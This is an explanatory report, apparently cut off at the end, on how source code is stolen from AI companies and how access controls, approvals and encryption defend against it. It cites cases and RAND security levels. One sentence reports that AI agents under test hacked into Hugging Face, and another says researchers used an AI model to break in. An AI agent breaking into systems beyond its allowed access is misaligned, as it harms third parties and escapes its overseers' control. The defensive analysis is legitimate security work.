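# Copying an AI system's source code and hiding it in a host system: how it can happen and how it is prevented and detected

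## The scenario, what is at stake and who might attempt it

AI companies record much of what they know in source code, the human-readable programs they use to train, test and run their systems. Someone who copies that code without permission may hide the copy inside a computer, beneath the layers that users and administrators ordinarily look at, until they can move or use it. The culprit could be an insider, who has legitimate access to the organisation's systems but uses it without authorisation, or an intruder, who gets in from outside, often through an employee's account. Moving data out of its owner's systems without authorisation is called exfiltration, and hiding a copy is often a way to postpone this until it is safer.

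The plan works only if four conditions hold together:

1. The thief can read the code.
2. The thief can copy all of it.
3. The host system (the computer on which the copy sits, with all its software) can hide the copy.
4. Nobody notices before the thief uses the copy.

If p₁ is the probability that the first condition holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on, then the whole plan succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. When every term is one half, that is one in sixteen. If the defender lowers any one term to one in twenty, the total falls to one in 160. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a defender doesn't need to control every condition. A company cannot make its code unreadable to its own programmers, but it can still try to lower the other three probabilities.

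The calculation makes defence look somewhat easier than it is, because each condition can be met in several ways, and preventing it means blocking all of them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that money spent against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that one forgotten, poorly guarded copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. A single stolen administrator account may also raise all four probabilities at once. The third condition matters only if the thief needs to wait. A thief who can send the code out immediately does not need to hide it on the company's machines, so making it impossible to hide code there would prevent this scenario but would not end theft.

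### Code, weights and insights

*Reflections on OpenAI*, a 2025 essay by a former OpenAI engineer, describes the company's codebase first-hand. OpenAI had a giant shared repository (a store of code and its history), written mostly in Python. It contained both libraries that Google veterans had designed for large scale and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Teams often built the same thing twice, and the engineer recalled seeing about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Part of a codebase like this contains the company's methods for training its models. Much of the rest is infrastructure that any large internet service needs, and a competitor would gain little from reading it.

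Model weights, unlike source code, are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. A third asset, algorithmic insights, overlaps with the code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, defines these as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes better model designs, cheaper ways of tuning a trained model and faster ways of running it, but excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. An insight such as a training recipe may be recorded in both the code and an internal document, and also remembered by the people who devised it, so a company could lose the recipe even if it guarded its code perfectly.

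The three assets differ greatly in size. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Code is far smaller. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that hackers took 450 repositories from the French developer Mistral in May 2026. The hackers advertised about five gigabytes of stolen data, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. A single product's code can be smaller still. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). At forty characters a line, that is around 20 megabytes.

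Insights can be smaller still. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario about AI development through 2027, counts a theft as successful if it takes one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of insights from a month, and compares this with two terabytes for the weights. (Dean puts the ratio at about a million to one, but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion.) These figures are a forecaster's assumptions, but the insights would still be much smaller than the weights if the figures were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, two terabytes take about 44 hours to send, five gigabytes take less than seven minutes and 20 megabytes take under two seconds. A person can memorise a kilobyte of text and take it out without using a network.

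More people also need access to source code than to weights, which is due more to the nature of the work than to company policy. Most staff who use a model never have to read its weights, because they send inputs and receive outputs through an interface that the company can build to resist copying. Programmers, however, must be able to read the code they change. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how far access to weights had to be restricted. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A company-wide limit in the tens is hardly conceivable for source code, given that OpenAI alone grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in the year that *Reflections on OpenAI* covers. A company can still divide the code so that each person reads only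 a part.

How far companies do so directly affects the second condition. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, whose story NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that the company stored most of its code in one repository, and that anybody with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. If that is right, a thief with an ordinary programmer's account could copy a great deal but not "all of it". Whether that matters depends on what the thief wants, because rebuilding a company's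 whole training system takes most of the relevant code, while a single valuable technique may fit in a few files.

RAND's recommendations for weights are based on the premise that a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and never on a laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not think this is possible for insights, because researchers also keep code on their own hard drives and in documents and collaboration tools. Conversations are even harder to contain. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to a statement in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

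The last difference, and the most important for judging who might attempt a theft, is what the thief gains. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. According to RAND, running it requires only two more things: computing power, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's basic design, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

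Stolen code produces nothing until somebody with enough computing power, data and engineering skill uses it to train a model, but it can then be reused for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen the method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to make all its later models more useful.

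The same paper cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that average rate, a thief that obtained a full year of a leading developer's improvements could match the developer's results with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The saving helps most if the thief is an organisation that already trains large models. A criminal group with a few rented machines would do better to steal weights, or to sell the code to somebody who can use it.

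Some techniques in an AI system's source code give an advantage for only weeks before rivals discover them or something better replaces them, though others stay valuable for years. A copy hidden for a year has therefore probably lost some of its value, so even a defence that only delays the thief is useful.

### The layers of a host system and the three states of encryption

How a copy can be hidden depends on the layers of software in a computer. The top layer consists of applications, the programs people use, such as text editors and databases. They run on an operating system, and every program reaches files, memory and devices through its core, the kernel. Beneath the operating system, many servers have a hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. The lowest layer is firmware, software stored in the hardware that runs before the operating system starts.

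Each layer normally gets its information about the machine from the layer below. A program that lists the files on a disk, for example, requests the list from the kernel instead of inspecting the disk itself. If someone has altered the kernel to leave out one folder, the program will display an incomplete list without an error. Software that conceals itself or other data in this way is called a rootkit, and the deeper it sits, the fewer of the machine's ordinary tools can detect it. However, the lower layers are harder to reach and to alter without breaking the computer, and another company may control them. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes OpenAI as running everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and customers of such a service generally rely on the provider to maintain the hypervisor and firmware.

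Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, is relevant to the first condition. Its effect depends on the state the data are in.

Encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who steals a disk or copies the files without the key. It does little against someone logged in with a valid account, because the system automatically decrypts the files for them.

Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network from eavesdroppers, but the data are unencrypted at each end, so an attacker who controls either end can still read them.

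Encryption in use is the newest of the three. A processor has to work on decrypted data, which the kernel or hypervisor of an ordinary machine can read in memory. Confidential computing addresses this by running the work in a trusted execution environment, whose memory the hardware is meant to keep unreadable even to the host's administrator. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not then ready for production. The benefit is narrower for source code. The technique can protect a program while it runs on a server, but programmers still need to see the code on a screen, and anyone who controls their machine or account can then read it too.

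### Attackers and the defences that match them

Whether any of these obstacles would stop an attack depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, based on the resources they can draw on, and pairs each with a security level that grades the defences that would probably stop it. The capacities are points along a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those before it.

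| Level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Resources at the start | What defences at this level should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | Likely stop most opportunistic efforts |
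| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure without access; or an insider's access | Likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Likely stop most standard operations |
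| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Could plausibly stop most such operations |

The wording in the last column gets weaker at higher levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The levels are cumulative. The upper ones are designed on the assumption that individual protections will fail, so RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

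RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a crime syndicate with a million dollars because defending against each takes a comparable investment. The syndicate has money and tools but starts outside the company, while the employee may have neither but starts with a working account and knows where things are. The measures against them overlap only in part, so level 3 contains both sets. Many of the precautions against insiders also help against an intruder who has taken over an employee's account, since the computer cannot always distinguish the two. Level 2 leaves out insiders, and RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company that has reached only that level. The third capacity does not cover agents placed in the company by a foreign intelligence service, who combine an employee's access with a state's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with these agents at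 level 4.

RAND has no security scale specifically for source code. The 2024 study set code aside to concentrate on weights. The 2026 study covers code as one of the places where insights reside, and defines five security levels for insights that supplement the levels for weights. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Readers can therefore learn little about the security of a developer's code from a claim that it has reached "level 3" unless they know which scale is meant.

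Both scales are based on expert judgement. For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately, and held follow-up interviews with eight experts. Most of the group worked in security, while one participant specialised in AI research and another in AI safety. The researchers used this input to catalogue 44 attack vectors, or individual techniques, in nine categories, from unauthorised code and stolen credentials to bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings of how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker and how well defences would counter it. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale and looked for levels at which the defences seemed too weak or too strong.

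The catalogue has stronger evidence behind it than the ratings. It takes 38 of its 44 techniques from the earlier framework, which looked for real attacks to support each entry and relied on expert testimony where the public record had none. The ratings are based on opinion, and experts disagreed most where the stakes are highest. In 2024 some thought the level 3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Experts agreed more about less capable attackers. The 2026 participants judged several techniques feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems, because these exploit the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

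The capacities are measured in people, time and money, so they also depend on how much a small team can do, and AI has changed that since the workshop met. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers, far fewer than the ten professionals of the third capacity, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model. The firm said they used those accounts to reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code repository.

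## How source code has been taken from AI companies

In most of the known cases, the thief used an account the company had issued, either as the employee who held it or as an outsider who had taken it over. Several cases involve documents or conversations and, as far as anyone has disclosed, no source code. These cases are still relevant because a thief who wants a technique may take it in whichever form is easiest to get.

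### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

The fullest record comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded this material to a personal account on Google's cloud service from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the Justice Department's March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

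Ding copied the contents of the original files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this got the material past Google's data loss prevention systems, which are meant to stop confidential data from leaving the network. Such systems often recognise a file by its label or by a fingerprint of its exact contents, and a new PDF made from pasted text may match neither. Prosecutors described the same copying method to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

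The number of files that prosecutors alleged were taken rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in a second one in February 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The government's eventual total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only some of these were trade secrets. Bloomberg Government reported 105 such documents, and the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, which are probably the same documents counted by page.

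The 1,255 documents average fewer than four a day over the eleven months. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of all 14,000 pages would fill about 42 megabytes. This is a small amount for a network to carry, so an alarm based only on the volume of outgoing data would probably not have detected the transfer.

The trade secrets concerned the hardware and software for training AI more than the models themselves. They covered Google's custom chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Ding took model weights or copied a code repository. Prosecutors argued that the documents would still let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files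 and a China startup* reports that in November 2023 he circulated a document in which his start-up proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China.

Ding's efforts to raise money for that start-up led to his exposure, according to prosecutors. Within a month of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company had offered him the post of chief technology officer. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023, where he met investors, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. Prosecutors say he did not tell Google about his connection to either company. In late 2023, about eighteen months after he began copying, Google learned that he had presented his company to potential investors at a public event in China, and it locked him out of its network.

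Ding also tried to hide what he was doing. Prosecutors said that he had a former intern swipe Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at work, and that he lied to an investigator who asked whether he had Google documents on his personal computer. He downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, months after the last upload and less than two weeks before he resigned.

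At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the material secret, which the law requires of a trade secret's owner. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential material incoherently. They also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell what he took. The jury deliberated for three hours and, on 29 January 2026, convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

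The argument about access failed in court, but it matters for security. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to model weights to the low tens of people. If the lawyers' figure is right, thousands of times as many people could read those documents. Ding needed no special privilege to read most of what he copied, and his reading would have looked much like any colleague's.

In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's convictions on seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He had finished uploading by spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from September and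 October 2023. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with the government since May 2022, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria responded that the theft was complete by April 2023 and that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, but Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*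 gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Upload records and the files on a suspect's laptop can prove that someone copied data, but they are weak evidence of whom the copy was for. Prosecutors had to reconstruct Ding's purpose from emails, travel and investor pitches, and the judge found that the dates did not fit. The sentence was also far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count. One case is too little to support a general rule about deterrence, but a company probably should not rely on the courts to deter an employee who expects to make a fortune.

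### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors have accused a second engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of taking information from OpenAI by a route that bypassed the company's computers. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested most of the evidence.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It was in a San Francisco conference room where executives held meetings and briefed government officials. Its main component sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

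The accusation differs from the Ding case in that the employee's access helped him less. Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book, but his job let him into the building and gave him internal tools for finding a target. Prosecutors said he used a productivity tool to look up the rooms where the company's leaders and outside partners met. According to a court filing described in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An AI assistant that can search a company's files saves a malicious insider as much work as it saves other employees.

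OpenAI said it identified the culprit with help from its own AI product. The physical evidence is partly circumstantial because the room had no camera in late September, although other cameras recorded Alfozan nearby. The company then installed one there, and prosecutors said it filmed him checking behind the television in early October.

Investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but on 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Many of these touched on "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He appeared to have uploaded some recordings to the file-sharing service Dropbox, and his phone contained a photograph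 of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. That statement is consistent with all of this, because a recording of people explaining a technique contains no code. Encryption and restricted repositories would not have protected those conversations.

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, but not with trade secret theft or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Prosecutors have stressed that he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government and has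 cooperated with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone. A court released him on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors then asked a judge to revoke at a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

### Intruders who reached messages and code

An outsider first has to gain the access that an employee already has. In 2023, an intruder broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. If so, staff had discussed those details where every employee could read them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, had written an internal memo that year about the risk of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some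 board members after the break-in.

Anthropic faced a similar claim in late October 2026, when the security start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contact information for customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. The two descriptions could both be accurate. Companies tend to list the data that they have to notify people about, while security firms have a commercial reason to emphasize the most valuable thing they saw.

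Intruders took source code from Meta by using stolen credentials (the passwords or digital keys that users use to prove who they are) to enter the company's repositories on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, reported in October that the hackers also took personal information about 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States, and that the company offered them credit monitoring.

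The system treats anyone with a valid credential as its proper user, so only other signs, such as a login from an unusual place or an unusual number of downloads, can reveal a theft with a stolen credential. The stolen material included staff data, which shows that a code repository may hold more than code. If it also holds passwords or keys, the thief can use them to steal from other systems.

The theft from Mistral in May 2026 is the clearest example of stolen code being put up for sale. The reported size of the theft, about five gigabytes, comes largely from the hackers' own advertisement. In September, Mistral's code was on sale again, and the company denied that it had been hacked a second time. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the material looked much like what had leaked in May.

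If Mistral is right, the episode shows how long a stolen copy can circulate. The company can change its passwords and fix the weakness that let the hackers in, but it cannot recall the files, and each new sale may look like a new breach. An outsider would find it hard to check the denial from the files alone, because a file unchanged since May would look the same whether hackers took it then or in September. Files the company wrote after May would be much better evidence of a second theft.

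Security researchers at Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI as a demonstration and reported what they found. Reuters dated the break-in to July 2026, but *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a day-by-day sequence, based partly on Hacktron's blog post, in which they started on 23 June and got in on 24 June. The June dates are probably correct because they are more specific. The researchers notified OpenAI about three hours after breaking into its user forum, and OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report.

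It is less clear what the researchers did with their access. Reuters wrote that they reached OpenAI's internal code through several employees' accounts, while Deutscher wrote that they used one. Neither version establishes that the researchers read a substantial part of the code or copied it. A hostile intruder with the same access could presumably have done both before the fix.

They entered through OpenAI's public forum and moved from there to an employee's account, because the forum shared a sign-in system with sensitive internal tools. The forum used a third-party component with a flaw that its developers had fixed about a year earlier, but the fix had not been applied to the forum. The security of OpenAI's code therefore depended partly on how promptly someone outside the company updated the forum.

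Attackers can also create such a weakness by poisoning a software package, which means adding malicious code to a component that many programmers install. The code runs with the permissions of whoever installed it and may collect the credentials on that machine. Programmers' computers are attractive targets because they usually have standing access to the repositories.

The timing of Hacktron's success is perhaps the most worrying detail, because few defenders plan for a protection to lose its value overnight when another company releases a product. On 23 June the researchers used one of Anthropic's Claude models to develop an attack that worked on their own test system but failed against OpenAI's forum, which had an additional safeguard. Anthropic released a newer model the next day, and with it the researchers quickly got past the safeguard.

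### The dispute over OpenAI's shared repository

How much an intruder with one account could take from OpenAI depends on how the company stores its code, which the company and its critics dispute. The five people who told Reuters about the shared repository said that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

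The complaints also covered research documentation, much of which OpenAI had kept on GitHub and Slack, where a determined thief might find the important parts without reading any code. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had introduced security weaknesses. OpenAI told Reuters it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and both the company and one of the critics said it has restricted access to sensitive work.

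Much of what the two sides say about the repository could be true at once, because a single repository may hold most of a company's code by volume while the most valuable part is kept elsewhere. The two sides disagree about what the shared repository contains. OpenAI says it does not hold critical details of the company's models, but sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal about the Hacktron break-in, whom Deutscher quotes, said the repository the researchers reached contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

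The two sides may be using different standards. An engineer might call a clever method for scheduling training jobs a secret, while a spokesperson might reserve "critical details" for the design of the newest model. One side may also be wrong. To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of the projects in the shared repository and who can read each one, which a company has good reasons not to publish.

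The critics have an interest in being proved right, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, so neither side's version deserves full trust. Hacktron's break-in partly supports the critics, because an employee's account did give access to internal code, but it does not show that the account gave access to everything.

A shared repository also helps programmers, who can reuse one another's work and trace a fault across projects without asking for permission. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. If he is right, a control that noticeably slows programmers down is likely to meet resistance, even if it is effective against theft.

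### Code released by mistake

In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code for Claude Code, a programming tool that customers run on their own computers. Anthropic has to send them a working program with every update, so a mistake in what the package includes can make readable source code public.

Restricting who could read the code inside the company would not have prevented this, because the staff who prepare a release need access to it. A more relevant protection is to have a person or tool outside the build process check the finished package. The damage also differs from that of losing a training system. A product's source code shows competitors how its features work and may help attackers look for flaws, but it does not give them the model the product relies on.

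After such an error, anyone who downloads the package before the company withdraws it has a copy, without needing to break in or hide the copy on the company's machines. Withdrawing the package does not remove the copies already made.

### Ordinary access and little sign of deep concealment

Of the four conditions for a successful theft, access was the easiest to meet in these cases. Google had given Ding permission to read the documents. The intruders at Meta used credentials that the system accepted, and Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code through an employee's account. Alfozan is a partial exception if the accusation is true, because he had to enter a room that was closed to him. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, which suggests that software agents can now be insiders too.

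The third condition, a host system that conceals the copy, is almost entirely absent from these cases. No public account describes anyone altering a kernel, a hypervisor or firmware to hide stolen code. Ding came closest, as he left his copy in place for months before moving it to his own machine, but he kept it in an ordinary cloud account and relied on nobody looking there. According to prosecutors, the recordings on Alfozan's computer were sorted by date and named after their contents. This suggests that he did not expect anyone to search for them. The hackers who targeted Mistral advertised their copy because they needed to find buyers.

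Known thefts may seldom involve deep concealment because thieves rarely need it when ordinary access lets them take the data out at once. Deep concealment may also work well enough that the cases involving it stay unknown. The public record includes only thefts that somebody noticed, announced or confessed to, so it underrepresents well-hidden ones.

A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose that half of all thefts used deep concealment, and that one in fifty of these was discovered, compared with one in two of the others. About 96 per cent of known thefts would then be simple ones. A list of eight known cases would have about a 73 per cent chance of including no deeply hidden copy, even though half of all thefts involved one.

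The public record is therefore poor evidence of how often capable attackers, above all states, hide code deep in a host system. It is much better evidence that a thief can succeed without doing so. Ding used a cloud account and the programs already on his laptop to copy documents for almost a year and keep them for several months more. His employer had far more security staff than most AI developers can afford.

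## Restricting who can read and copy the code

In most of the known thefts, the thief used a working account, so what they could take depended largely on what that account could open. Security specialists try to limit this by giving each person or program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. This lowers the first two probabilities in the scenario, that a thief can read the code and that they can copy all of it.

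### One request to read a repository

In a well-protected system, before a programmer can read the code in a repository that contains a valuable training recipe, even to fix a fault, she proves who she is, the system compares her role and circumstances with a policy and grants access for a limited time, a colleague approves the request, and a separate service releases the decryption key. The scale by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues phases in such checks, including stronger proof of identity from level 1, role checks from level 2 and time limits from level 3. It requires a second person only at level 4, for the most sensitive insights.

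Users usually prove their identity through multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. This stops a thief who has only the password, and passwords are easy to get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat two figures from RAND's earlier study: 57 per cent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. Multifactor authentication fails if the thief persuades a programmer to approve a login, or copies the cookie that keeps the programmer's browser signed in, bypassing the login. It also doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can log in as themselves.

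Next, the system checks whether this person may open this repository. A role-based rule might admit every training engineer. An attribute-based rule also checks the project, the location and the condition of the device, so it refuses a valid account on an unknown laptop. Such a rule might have stopped the intruders who entered Meta's repositories with stolen credentials, if they were working from their own machines.

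These rules fail mostly because of mistakes. People change teams and keep their old permissions, and administrators leave databases open. In more than 11 per cent of reported American data breaches, the organisation had unintentionally disclosed its own data, according to another RAND figure. The rules also protect only the repository, and the same code may exist in a backup, an abandoned branch or a colleague's downloads folder.

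The third step is to make the permission expire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want administrators to receive special powers only for a stated reason, such as a ticket describing a fault, and to lose them automatically afterwards. A company can handle permission to read code the same way. If the programmer has access to the repository only for the eight hours a month she needs it, a thief who takes over her account at a random moment has about a 1 per cent chance of being able to read the code at that moment.

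However, a thief can wait for the next grant of access, and copying the code takes far less than the few hours a grant lasts. Ending the grant doesn't remove copies that already exist. At Level 4, working copies should expire by themselves, but the software that opens them has to enforce the expiry date, so a user can avoid it by saving the text somewhere else.

Requiring a second person's approval stops a dishonest employee acting alone, or a thief with only one stolen account. It fails if the approver agrees out of habit, which is likely when requests are frequent and nearly all are legitimate. The approver also sees only the stated reason for the request, not what the programmer later does with the code.

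### How much a second person helps

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control of any one person's access, whether through a bribe or a stolen password, and that the chances are independent. If n people have access and the attacker needs to control only one of them, the probability of success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the system requires two people, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

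| People with access | People the attacker needs | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 2 | 26% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% |

Restricting access to fewer people and requiring a second person's approval each help, but they help much more together. With a two-person rule among 100 people, an attacker still has about a one-in-four chance, because there are 4,950 possible pairs. Among ten people, there are only 45. Adding an approval step to a repository open to the whole engineering staff therefore helps less than a company might think.

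The figure of 0.4 per cent also assumes that each person's decision to help the attacker is independent of the others', which is rarely true of colleagues. They know each other, and one may recruit another. If a dishonest member of the group of ten has a 10 per cent chance of persuading another to help, the probability that the attacker gets two people roughly triples, to about 1.3 per cent.

Colleagues also tend to use the same kind of laptop, the same software packages and the same sign-in system. Hacktron got into OpenAI through a public forum that shared its sign-in system with internal tools, a weakness no individual employee could have avoided by being careful. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw exposes all ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success is about 1.4 per cent, and the shared flaw accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Requiring a third approver would lower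 the total only to about 1.0 per cent. Making the approvals less alike would help more, for example by having the second person use a different kind of device and a separate sign-in system.

The approval rule is enforced by software that someone administers. An intruder who can edit the list of approvers can approve their own request, and one who can read the disks that store the repository doesn't need approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list undermining the access control system and bypassing it as two of their nine categories of attack. In either case the number of people in the group no longer matters, which is a reason to enforce the rule with encryption keys as well as software.

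### Who holds the key

The RAND scale requires full-disk encryption at level 2 for every device that stores insights, but this encryption protects data only while the disk is locked. Once the programmer logs in, her laptop unlocks the disk and keeps the key in memory. It then decrypts files for a malicious program running under her account just as it does for her text editor, because the encryption works at too low a level to distinguish programs by their purpose.

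An unlocked computer can also leave copies of its memory on disk. It writes all of its memory there when it hibernates, and moves part of it to overflow files when it runs short of memory. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want companies to disable hibernation and encrypt the overflow files. Level 3 also requires companies to control the disk keys centrally, so that they can revoke or destroy them remotely if someone loses a laptop.

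A company can narrow the gap by encrypting each repository separately and keeping the master key in another machine, usually a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and is designed never to release it. Typically, the module decrypts only the repository's own key and passes it to the server, which uses it to decrypt the repository and holds it in memory until the work is done.

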